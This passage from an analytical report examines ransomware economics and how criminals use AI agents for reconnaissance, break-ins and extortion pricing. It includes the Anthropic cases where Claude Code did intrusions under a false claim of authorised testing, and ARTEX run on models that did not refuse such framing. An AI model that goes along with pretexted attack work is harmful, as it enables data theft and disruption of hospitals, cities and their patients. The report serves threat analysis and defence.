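|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, May 2019 | about $100,000 | refused | $18.2 million |
| Riviera Beach, Florida, May 2019 | about $600,000 | paid | at least $941,000 |
| Lake City, Florida, June 2019 | about $460,000 | paid | unknown |
| Ireland's health service, May 2021 | about $20 million | refused | about €80 million by late 2022 |
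| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | about $22 million | paid | about $3.1 billion |

Baltimore is the standard warning against refusing to pay, because it apparently lost $18.2 million after turning down a ransom demand of about $100,000. About $10 million of that was money the city spent or planned to spend on recovery. The other $8.2 million was revenue that its budget office expected to lose or collect late, such as water bills that the city could not send out. Baltimore is also far bigger than the two Florida cities, with about 590,000 residents, so the $18.2 million came to about $31 per resident.

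Lake City's ransom alone cost about $38 for each of its roughly 12,000 residents, and staff were still decrypting files weeks after the payment. Riviera Beach agreed to spend $941,000 on new computers as well as the ransom, a total of about $44 for each of its roughly 35,000 residents. These sums leave out much of the staff time and other recovery work in both cities, so it isn't clear from them that paying was cheaper.

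Paying was cheaper for the officials who made the decision, however, because insurance covered all but $10,000 of Lake City's ransom and all but $25,000 of Riviera Beach's. A council choosing between a small charge to its own budget and weeks of disruption has little reason to refuse.

The two Florida cities often cited as evidence that local governments pay did what most victims did in 2019, when about 77% of Coveware's clients paid. Baltimore, which refused, was the exception. Most victims now refuse, so these three cases are weak evidence of what a city would do today.

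Ireland's case is close to a test of what a ransom buys. The government refused to pay Conti about $20 million for a decryption key and a promise not to publish patients' data, but Conti gave the health service the key for free, which is the main thing a paying victim gets. Recovery still took months, and the service had spent about €80 million on the attack by late 2022. An independent review by the accounting firm PwC concluded that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key. But Ireland bore most of the cost even with the key, so paying $20 million would not have avoided it.

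Change Healthcare is the strongest example of a health company paying a large ransom. An ALPHV affiliate used stolen credentials to get in through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. The attack stopped pharmacies and hospitals across the United States from processing insurance claims. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid 350 bitcoin, worth about $22 million, and said it did so to protect patients' data.

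UnitedHealth's ransom payment did not end the extortion. The affiliate complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV's administrators had kept the whole payment, and claimed it still had the stolen data. ALPHV shut down, and in April 2024 a newer group, RansomHub, announced that it had the data and demanded another payment. UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the breach had affected the information of about 190 million people. It had to rebuild much of Change Healthcare's technology, and it put the total cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom.

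If the complaint was true, the affiliate earned nothing from one of the largest ransoms on record, so its R in the formula for expected return was zero. Its 90% share would have been almost $20 million, but the core group controlled the address that received the money.

The $22 million payment became public within days, so other criminals could see that a healthcare company had paid. The security firm Recorded Future counted 44 attacks on healthcare organisations in April 2024, the most it had recorded in a month. The payment may have caused this, but so may ALPHV's decision the previous December to let its affiliates attack hospitals, or affiliates moving to new groups after police action against LockBit in February. One month's count isn't enough to tell which.

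Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Cencora, an American drug distributor, had paid a still larger ransom of $75 million earlier that year, the largest known. If the $892 million that Chainalysis counted for 2024 includes this payment and Change Healthcare's, the two companies paid about 11% of it. Both were suppliers, not hospitals, and had annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, counting UnitedHealth's for Change Healthcare. Even the smaller payment would be about a tenth of an average American general hospital's annual revenue.

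## How are extortionists using AI?

Most victims now refuse to pay, so an extortionist usually has to attack several to earn one ransom. Much of the work is finding ways into networks, exploring them and reading stolen files, and criminals have begun to hand this work to AI. Some use a language model as an assistant that drafts emails, translates messages and corrects code. Others use an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction.

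The most detailed evidence comes from AI companies, which can review what a criminal asked their models to do. This evidence leaves out criminals whom the companies did not catch or who ran models on their own computers.

### One operator, at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers, to steal data from apparently at least 17 organisations in a month. The victims of this data-only extortion included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

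Claude did most of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins it collected passwords, explored the networks and disguised malware to evade security software. Then it copied data and organised what was most useful for blackmail or sale, including patient records and bank details. The operator's standing instructions covered preferred methods, how to prioritise targets and a false story that the work was authorised security testing. Within those instructions, Claude made many of the decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

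Claude also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, which LockBit's affiliates had done by hand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and a few were higher. The ransom notes included details of the victim's finances and number of employees, a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry.

Claude drew up "profit plans", as Anthropic calls them, with several ways of making money from each victim. Anthropic published a simulated example for an organisation with many donors. It compares blackmailing the organisation, selling its data and blackmailing its largest donors one by one, and estimates the likely income and chance of success, which are rough versions of R and p in the formula for expected return. Anthropic does not say how accurate such estimates were or whether any victim paid. The case shows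 that one person with an agent could do work for which Conti kept dozens of people on salary, but not that the work was profitable.

Anthropic also caught someone selling ransomware that AI had written and another criminal using AI to analyse logs of stolen passwords and profile the victims.

### Leaked passwords and stolen customer data

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable and novel operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so its cases are not typical. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the group that stole data from Zara and other brands in April 2026. ShinyHunters accounted for 12% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter, more than any other named group.

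These affiliates mostly collected whatever passwords and access keys they could find and attacked the organisations they could get into, rather than choosing attractive companies first. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million mobile apps and search them for keys that developers had left inside by mistake. A second automated search collected programmers' access keys. Together the two searches gave the operator a way into most of their confirmed victims. Affiliates also scanned the internet for weak systems and deceived employees by phone.

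AI seems to have mattered most once attackers had a working key. The operator gave an agent a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to figure out an unfamiliar system, write the programs it needed and keep trying. Operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. One attack went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, an affiliate who had broken into a software supplier took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied login tokens (which allow access without a password) for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Across the cases in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

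The victims included a technology provider, an airline, an energy company and a French retail chain. The operators took more than a terabyte of data from the technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company to pay a ransom. At the energy company, they claimed they could control the car chargers in customers' homes. When they broke into a software supplier, they often threatened to leak its customers' data as well as its own. Anthropic does not give the sums they demanded. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws while extorting them.

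The affiliates also stole victims' paid access to AI models, and used one victim's account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That victim therefore paid part of the cost of the attacks, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

Another case in the report involves a Russian-speaking criminal with a history of attacking hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from the victim or by selling the data. The criminal then tried variations of one successful attack on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. AI agents, some of them unsupervised, searched for weaknesses and tested them, while the criminal defined each target.

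### ARTEX

An AI company can ban a criminal from its own models, but some attack software works with many models. ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, in which security staff look for an organisation's weaknesses by attacking it with its permission. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents pursues it with little further direction.

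According to an FBI notice of 13 November 2026, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), various malicious actors had used the program ARTEX since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, including healthcare and government. Some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic that may set off alarms, but the attackers can finish before defenders organise a response.

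ARTEX has no language model of its own. Attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. These showed no sign of refusing when the user presented the attack as security testing.

The FBI singled out two campaigns, neither aimed at healthcare or local government. One affected customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations. The other was a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which came to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven institutions lost personal data on at least 68,000 people, including their incomes and borrowing histories. South Korea's president said AI had made hacking easy "even without specialized skills".

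The security company CrowdStrike traced the thefts to a Chinese-speaking hacker who used ARTEX and Claude, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). However, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker ran ARTEX on a DeepSeek model and used Claude Code, but with models from other companies.

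CrowdStrike thought the attacker behind the South Korean bank hacks might be financially motivated. But Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, adds that the attacker's own records contained no specific plan for making money. If this second-hand account is right, the attacker could steal from several banks without being set up to collect a ransom.

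After the attacks, Autumn-27 stopped releasing public versions of ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some presumably belonged to legitimate testers.

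On 5 December the FBI issued a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). It covers ARTEX and similar programs, which attackers have used since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI. The programs in the notices run on language models that anyone can buy access to, though the term may suggest a machine far beyond human abilities.

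Other attackers in 2026 also used AI against many victims. In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a financially motivated criminal who ran a team of AI agents. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026) covers a campaign against more than 1,200 websites, in which some successful break-ins cost roughly $50.

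### How would a victim know?

The cases prove that some criminals use AI agents, but not that the practice is common. A much-quoted estimate, reported in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), comes from a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for login systems. The respondents were 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*.

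Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) also says that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and 44% said that attackers had exploited their own AI systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline figure is probably their sum. If so, more than half of it refers to attacks on victims' AI systems, such as taking over an assistant with access to company files. Criminals may have done that without using AI themselves. The share reporting AI as the attacker's tool would then be 40%.

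Even 40% is hard to trust, because victims rarely see how the attacker worked. A well-written phishing email could come from a language model or from a fluent criminal. In the cases above, investigators had much better evidence. Anthropic had its own records of what users asked Claude to do, and CrowdStrike found files that the attacker had left open to the internet. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) describes an intrusion in which the firm recovered notes that AI agents had kept on each stage of the attack. The agents tried several software flaws until one worked, spread through the network and stole sensitive data. None of their techniques was new, so the methods alone might not have shown that AI was involved.

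AI agents leave some signs in a victim's own records. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that agents used standard hacking tools but left distinct traces. The FBI lists very fast decisions, rapid changes to a request that has just failed, and immediate use of newly found passwords as signs. Someone has to keep and examine the records to find them, but 35% of the victims in Sophos' 2026 survey attributed the attack partly to a shortage of security staff. Victims could therefore miss the use of AI, or wrongly blame it because an attack with a new weapon is easier to excuse than a failure to update a server.

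A second survey, by the security company Proofpoint, has a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports that 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective, for example through more convincing emails. To know that, a victim would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI. Victims can observe some of what Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) counts, such as whether an incident began with a malicious link (47%) or looked legitimate enough for employees not to suspect it (40%). Neither requires AI, because criminals were sending convincing links before language models existed.

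Researchers who studied the attacks themselves found a smaller role for AI. The security firm Securin found that only a few campaigns in 2025 depended on AI to work, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*. Groups commonly used AI to write phishing and extortion messages and to translate and fix code, but people still made the operational decisions. The incident-response firm Arete studied a campaign against one make of security equipment and concluded in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* that AI makes attackers more efficient at scale but does not replace technical skill.

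These findings and the surveys can both be right. If using a chatbot to polish a ransom note counts as using AI in an attack, a figure well above half is believable. Attacks run mostly by AI agents were probably rare until the middle of 2026. They have since become more common, but Beazley Security still thought a single one was worth describing at length among a quarter's cases.

### Phone calls, passwords and software flaws

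If agents were already behind most attacks, more break-ins should start with software flaws, because agents can look for flaws and try them in bulk. But the share that started this way fell until the summer of 2026. Exploited flaws caused 36% of the attacks in Sophos' 2023 survey, 32% in each of the next two and 18% in 2026, when malicious emails (26%), phishing (24%) and stolen credentials (23%) all overtook them. Sophos ran the 2026 survey between January and March and asked about the previous 12 months, so all of these attacks happened before ARTEX existed.

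Coveware saw much the same in its cases for the second quarter of 2026. Phishing and other deception were the most common ways in, while the use of stolen credentials rose and the exploitation of flaws declined. Attackers talked help desks into resetting passwords or logged in with credentials they had bought or found. Members of the Silent Ransom Group phoned law firms and even visited them in person, which AI agents cannot yet do.

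This evidence counts against the idea that AI-driven searches for flaws were the main cause of extortion up to June 2026. It is weaker evidence about AI's role in general. Criminals may have used a language model to prepare the emails and calls, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often got in with leaked keys and then used AI agents for the rest of the attack. In a survey, those attacks would appear under stolen credentials.

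The third quarter looked different. While the share of Beazley Security's ransomware cases that began with an exploited service doubled to 28%, the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%. The number of incidents reported to the firm also rose by 38%. The table applies these percentages to an imaginary 100 cases in the second quarter, on the assumption that the firm could identify the entry route equally often in both quarters:

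| Entry route | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited services | 14 | 39 |
| Stolen credentials | 67 | 65 |
| Other routes | 19 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 138 |

Criminals used stolen credentials about as often as before, while attacks through software flaws nearly tripled. Attacks by other routes also grew, including fake error pages that trick people into running malicious software.

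The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, but Beazley Security offers another explanation, in which AI helps attackers indirectly. Software companies now use AI to find flaws in their own products, and the number of published flaws rose by nearly 80% in one quarter, to about 37,000. Microsoft issued more than 900 fixes in September, compared with the usual 50 to 150 a month. Most IT teams cannot install that many in a month, and criminals study each fix to learn what it repairs. An attacker could therefore benefit without using AI. One firm's figures for one quarter are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Sophos had warned that AI's ability to find flaws might reverse the earlier decline.

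This trend matters particularly to small hospitals and towns. Coveware finds that attackers more often get into smaller organisations through unpatched flaws and poorly protected remote access, while large companies are more exposed to targeted deception.

### Does AI steer criminals towards critical services?

No documented case shows that AI steers extortionists toward critical services. Anthropic describes the targeting in its 2025 case as opportunistic. The operator used scans and public information to find exposed organisations, which included hospitals, emergency services, a defence contractor and a financial institution. ARTEX's users have attacked healthcare, government and eight other sectors.

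One detail of the 2025 case suggests a preference for government victims. In a simulated summary of the operator's work, the criminal connects to several organisations, drops the commercial ones and concentrates on a government financial institution. Claude's negotiation advice then lists the victim's government status and the political consequences of a leak. Anthropic wrote the summary as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about any particular victim, and it does not show whether Claude or the operator chose the target. The sequence does resemble the NCSC's earlier account of criminals who break in first and choose their victims afterwards.

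The attackers who did choose an industry in advance targeted banks, hotel-booking platforms and AI companies. The choice of AI companies was clearly the criminal's own, because the aim was to reach an unreleased model.

AI could still lead criminals to break into more hospitals and cities, even if they don't prefer those targets. According to the FBI's November notice, ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals, and hospitals and local governments have many of both. The sector counts for the third quarter of 2026 show little effect so far. Governments' share of attacks did not rise, and attacks on healthcare grew only somewhat faster than attacks overall.

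AI may matter more after the break-in. Crews with access to many networks used to leave some of them alone because nobody had time to read the files. An AI agent can read them, find the insurance policy, the patient records or the regulator's name, and write a demand to match, as Claude did in 2025. Towns and clinics that crews once ignored could then receive demands too.

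## What happens to expected returns when reconnaissance and entry become cheap?

AI agents can look for weak systems, break in and read stolen files with little human labour. This mainly lowers the entry cost, c_e in the expected return s(pR − c_m) − c_e, which an attacker pays on every attempt. Attacks on hospitals and cities then become more profitable, but so do attacks on other victims. Cheaper entry also draws in more criminals, while some of the work, such as bargaining, remains as slow as before. Hospitals and cities could therefore suffer many more attacks without becoming more attractive than other victims.

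### Many victims, or close attention to one

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, analysed how language models would change computer crime before criminals were widely using agents. They start from a simple equation:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it

The cost of finding a flaw depends little on how many organisations use the program. Suppose it takes $50,000 of skilled work to find an unknown flaw and build an attack on it. If 10,000 organisations use the program, this adds $5 to the cost of breaking into each one. If only 20 hospitals use it, it adds $2,500 each. Criminals therefore concentrated on popular software, and obscurity gave some protection to a laboratory system used in only a few hospitals. If AI could find the flaw and build the attack for $1,000,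 the cost per hospital would fall to $50.

The price of labour also limited what criminals did after breaking in. They could attack many victims in the same way or study one closely, but could rarely afford both. Herley had made a similar argument about phishing. Carlini and colleagues think this is why ransomware became so popular. Almost everyone wants their files back, so the criminal doesn't need to know anything about the victim. Some victims might pay more to keep a secret, but finding it meant reading everything.

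To test whether a language model could do the reading, the researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a former American energy company. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the language model $60 to $100. In a harder test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails and prompted it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It identified one man's affair with a colleague. Processing every employee's emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars.

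The researchers also had a model search 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for security flaws. It reported 54, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The search cost $270. Companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for a report of this type of flaw, and a flaw in a tiny extension would be worth far less to a criminal, so the researchers judged that the attack would not yet be profitable.

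They concluded in May 2025 that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but would become profitable as models got cheaper. Prices were already falling fast. GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 had cost at launch, and was better at finding passwords.

This conclusion was mostly about ordinary people's devices and little-used software. Reading an organisation's files was probably worth the money even then. Once an attacker has leverage over the invented regional hospital, the attacker's expected income is $160,000, so spending $3,000 to read the hospital's emails would pay off if it raised that income by 2%.

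### What an attempt costs now

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, August 2025) describes a prototype in which a language model carries out an attack on a computer by itself. The model surveys the machine, picks out valuable files, encrypts, copies or destroys them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. A complete run costs about $0.70 in model usage. The researchers expected such programs to make it worthwhile to attack victims who were "previously uneconomical". However, the prototype starts on a computer that the criminal has already infected, and the study leaves out negotiation and payment, so the $0.70 covers only a small part of what an extortionist spends.

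The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the cost of a much harder task, taking over a simulated company network with strong security controls (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Unlike in an earlier simulation, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time.

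Criminals could not simply repeat this for $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The models began roughly where a criminal would be after getting a first foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. However, AISI believes the models can probably do more than the test required.

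A criminal can buy access to a network, which sold for an average of $439 in 2026, so access plus a $168 run would cost about $600. This excludes the operator's time, rented servers and replacing accounts that AI companies ban. Most criminals also have to use weaker but cheaper models. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to freely available attack programs, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

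### The four victims again

An entry cost of $500 is therefore a reasonable guess for the near future, though nobody has measured it in real attacks. The table applies it to the four invented victims from the earlier example, where entry cost $5,000. The last column also cuts c_m, the cost of running the extortion, to a fifth of its earlier value, assuming AI takes over much of the negotiating and data handling. Amounts are in thousands of dollars per attempt.

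| Victim | Original return | c_e cut from 5 to 0.5 | c_m also cut to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | −1 | +3.5 | +4.3 |
| Regional hospital | +2 | +6.5 | +7.3 |
| Manufacturer | +3 | +7.5 | +8.3 |
| Small clinic | −4.76 | −0.26 | +0.7 |

Cheap entry turns an attack on the town from a loss into a profit. A saving much smaller than 90% would be enough, because the town is profitable to attack at any entry cost below $4,000. The clinic is profitable to attack only if entry costs less than $240 or the extortion itself gets cheaper.

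The same change lowers the smallest ransom that makes a town worth attacking. With the original costs and a 50% chance of payment, a criminal needed to keep at least $120,000 from each town that paid. Cheap entry lowers that to $30,000, and adding cheap extortion lowers it to $14,000. Criminals have attacked few small towns, roughly one in a thousand in Barracuda's 2019 figures. If they hit one in a hundred, there would be about 185 such attacks in the United States alone, about as many as Comparitech counted against governments of every size worldwide in the first half of 2026.

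If AI saves $4,500 on every attempt, every victim becomes $4,500 more profitable, and the manufacturer stays $1,000 ahead of the hospital. But AI may not help equally against every victim. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports an NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Hospitals and local governments have a lot of old technology. If AI raised the chance of gaining leverage over the hospital from 5% to 5.8% and did nothing for attacks on the manufacturer, the hospital would become the better target.

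AI could also lower the chance of success, since agents generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Martin reports that the NCSC finds them easy to detect, although it warns that future programs may be stealthier. But a criminal who pays less per attempt can tolerate more failures. With an entry cost of $500, the hospital would still return more than the original $2,000 if at least one attempt in 56 succeeded, compared with one in 20 before. The town would be profitable if one attempt in 80 succeeded. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about models that report flaws that don't exist. If a tenth of attacks fail for this reason, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the income.

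### Extortion becomes the limit

In the earlier example, the crew had few skilled hours and used them all on manufacturers, so it did not attack the hospital. When AI agents do the break-ins, the crew can attack both, and its negotiators' time becomes scarce instead.

Suppose that a crew's agents can reach 200 organisations of each kind and try them all at $500 an attempt. They would gain leverage over about 20 towns, 10 hospitals, 10 manufacturers and 24 clinics. If each extortion takes the same amount of the crew's time, the crew would start with the manufacturers, which are worth the most after the break-in ($160,000 each), followed by hospitals ($140,000), towns ($40,000) and clinics ($2,000).

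| Extortions the crew can run | Manufacturers | Hospitals | Towns | Clinics | Hospitals' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 25% |
| 64 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 16% |

A crew that can run only 15 extortions ignores the towns even though it already has access to 20 of them. It has no reason to spend more on break-ins unless they produce better victims. The price of access fits this picture. The average fell by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2026, while the number of attacks rose. If a shortage of ways in were holding extortionists back, they should have bid the price up. (The quality of the access on sale may also have fallen, which would lower the average.)

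Extorting the 24 clinics as well would earn the crew only $48,000 after costs. If AI cut the cost of each extortion (c_m) to a fifth of its old level, the same clinics would earn it $240,000. Cheaper entry is therefore enough to make towns targets, but clinics become targets only if extortion gets cheaper too.

### Number and share

In the table, as the crew's capacity grows, it extorts twice as many hospitals, but hospitals' share of its victims halves. The rising number would not mean that criminals had started to prefer hospitals. Hospitals would not be safer because their share had fallen, since harm to patients depends on the number of hospitals attacked. If criminals interrupted twice as many hospitals, with the same effects as before, about twice as many patients would die, regardless of what happened to factories.

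The share of attacks that hit critical services as a whole is harder to predict, because towns are also critical services and the invented example contains far too many of them. The United States has about 91,000 local governments and 5,000 general hospitals, but about six million firms with employees. Hospitals and local governments are less than 2% of organisations, but governments alone accounted for 5% of the attacks Comparitech recorded worldwide in 2025. If cheap entry spread attacks evenly across all organisations, the government share would fall.

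Local governments' share will probably not fall that far, because most of the six million firms are too small to be worth extorting, and so are many special districts and townships. Leaving out firms with fewer than 20 employees reduces the total to well under a million. If about 30,000 local governments are of comparable size, they would make up around 4% of the remaining organizations, close to their present share.

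Healthcare's share of attacks could rise or fall. Healthcare employers, most of them small practices, make up 9% of firms, while the sector accounts for 6% of attacks in Comparitech's count and 13% of complaints to the FBI. More attacks on dentists and family doctors could raise healthcare's share even as hospitals' share fell.

The number of attacks on governments rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, but their share of all attacks stayed at about 5%. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue them.

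### Reading the victim's files

AI could push criminals back towards particular hospitals and cities by reducing the work of reading a victim's files. The accounts show what the victim can afford, the insurance policy shows who else might pay, and other records show which services depend on the locked systems. Criminals have long used such documents to set demands, but a person had to find and understand them. With an AI agent, a crew can do this for every network it enters.

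An invented example shows how much the information might be worth. Suppose that a criminal has leverage over 100 hospitals. Fifteen would pay up to $1 million each, 25 would pay up to $400,000, 20 would pay up to $150,000, and 40 would pay nothing. A criminal who cannot tell them apart has to ask them all for the same amount:

| Demand | Hospitals that pay | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 60 | $9 million |
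| $400,000 | 40 | $16 million |
| $1 million | 15 | $15 million |
| The most each will pay | 60 | $28 million |

The best single demand is $400,000, and 40% of the hospitals pay it, as in the original example. A criminal who knew each hospital's limit would earn 75% more, and the payment rate would rise from 40% to 60% because hospitals with little money would get demands they could meet. With cheap entry, the expected return from an attempt on a hospital would rise from $6,500 to $12,500, well above the manufacturer's $7,500.

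But the criminal can read the manufacturer's files too. If better pricing also raised income from manufacturers by 75%, an attempt on one would return about $14,250, still more than an attempt on a hospital. Hospitals would become more profitable relative to other victims only if they differed from one another more than other victims do, in ways that criminals could learn from their files. Nobody has measured whether they do, but it is possible, since one hospital may have working backups and neighbours who can take its patients, while another of the same size has neither.

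No real criminal will know each victim's limit. Files show what an organisation could pay, but its managers may not agree to pay that much. Insurance documents are probably still informative, since insured victims in the Dutch data paid much more than uninsured ones.

Better information also helps criminals decide whom to leave alone. A crew short of negotiators would drop a city if they learned that it had tested backups, no insurance and a legal ban on paying ransoms. At present, such a city may get the same demand as its neighbour because the criminals don't know how the two differ. Easier reconnaissance could therefore shift attacks from prepared organisations to unprepared ones in the same sector, and sector totals would not show the shift.

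### Crowded markets

The calculations so far hold the chance of payment and the ransom constant, as if only one crew had cheap AI. In practice, its competitors can get the same programs. When an activity that anyone can enter becomes more profitable, newcomers usually compete until the extra profit is gone.

There are already signs of crowding. Network access has become cheaper, which Chainalysis linked to AI-assisted tools and oversupply. Criminals' income per claimed victim also fell in 2025. Crowding could explain that fall, but so could better backups and greater scepticism about criminals' promises. AI agents were rare for most of 2025, so they probably explain little of that year's change.

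Crowding could reduce each part of the return. Two crews may break into the same hospital, which is unlikely to pay both. Victims may refuse to pay if they hear that other organisations paid and then received another demand. Software companies and security teams respond to a wave of attacks by closing the most common ways in, which lowers s for all attackers.

Competition can take away criminals' profits without ending the attacks. With an entry cost of $5,000, attacking the hypothetical hospital stops being profitable once the payment rate falls from 40% to 30%. With an entry cost of $500, the rate has to fall to 7.5%, or to 3.5% if extortion also costs a fifth as much. Criminals could therefore keep attacking hospitals even when more than nine in ten refuse to pay. Each criminal would earn little, but hospitals would still suffer the interruptions, so a falling payment rate doesn't prove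 that the problem is shrinking.

### Negotiators, promises and police

The largest uncertainty in the second AI column of the four-victim table is whether extortion can become five times cheaper. A model can write messages in any language at any hour, which would make long negotiations cheaper for criminals. But neither AISI's test nor the *Ransomware 3.0* prototype involved negotiating with a real victim, so they provide no evidence that AI is good at getting victims to pay.

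Laundering may remain slow for longer. A criminal with ten times as many paying victims has ten times as many payments to hide, and has to rely on exchanges and intermediaries that the police also watch. If launderers can't keep up with demand, they can charge more. A higher percentage fee would reduce R, the amount the criminal keeps, so some of the savings from AI would go to launderers. If each payment also has a fixed handling cost, laundering takes a larger share of the ransom from smaller victims. A $1,000 cost is 0.25% of a $400,000 ransom but 10% of a $10,000 one.

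Criminals can also work alone more easily when reconnaissance and entry take less effort. A lone operator keeps the roughly 20% of each ransom that would go to a core group, and needs the group's software less if a model can write some of it. But victims pay in exchange for promises, and an unknown criminal has no reputation for keeping them. If an affiliate keeps $400,000 of a $500,000 ransom and 40% of victims pay, a lone operator demanding the same ransom earns as much only if at least 32% pay, so a modest amount of distrust would cancel the advantage. The share of lone operators in Coveware's cases fell in the third quarter of 2026, though unbranded criminals may be attacking small organisations that never hire Coveware.

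Distrust could hurt established groups too. Victims cannot easily tell a careful criminal from an amateur who will lose the decryption key, so a few well-publicised failures may discourage them from paying anyone. Fewer payments would benefit potential victims in the long run, but would not help a hospital that had paid and still could not open its files.

When entry is cheap, police attention deters each attack less. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $4 million loss cancelled the attacker's whole return from the hospital. With cheap entry, the return falls only from $6,500 to $4,500, and the chance of the loss would have to be 3.25% to eliminate it.

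However, a crew that attacks more victims also risks being caught more often. If it successfully extorts ten hospitals instead of one, its chance of being caught at least once rises from 1% to nearly 10%. Using a commercial AI model adds another risk, because the company may keep records and ban the account or tell the police. A crew can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, if one is good enough.

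These risks might lead crews to prefer many small victims to one large hospital. An attack on a town that pays $30,000 is less likely to draw the FBI's best investigators than one that forces a hospital group to divert ambulances across several states. If so, easier entry would shift attacks from large critical services to small ones, which have the fewest people to deal with them.

### Official forecasts

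British officials have published the most specific forecasts. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of computer intrusion more effective and efficient through 2027, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. In November 2026 its head, Richard Horne, saw a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

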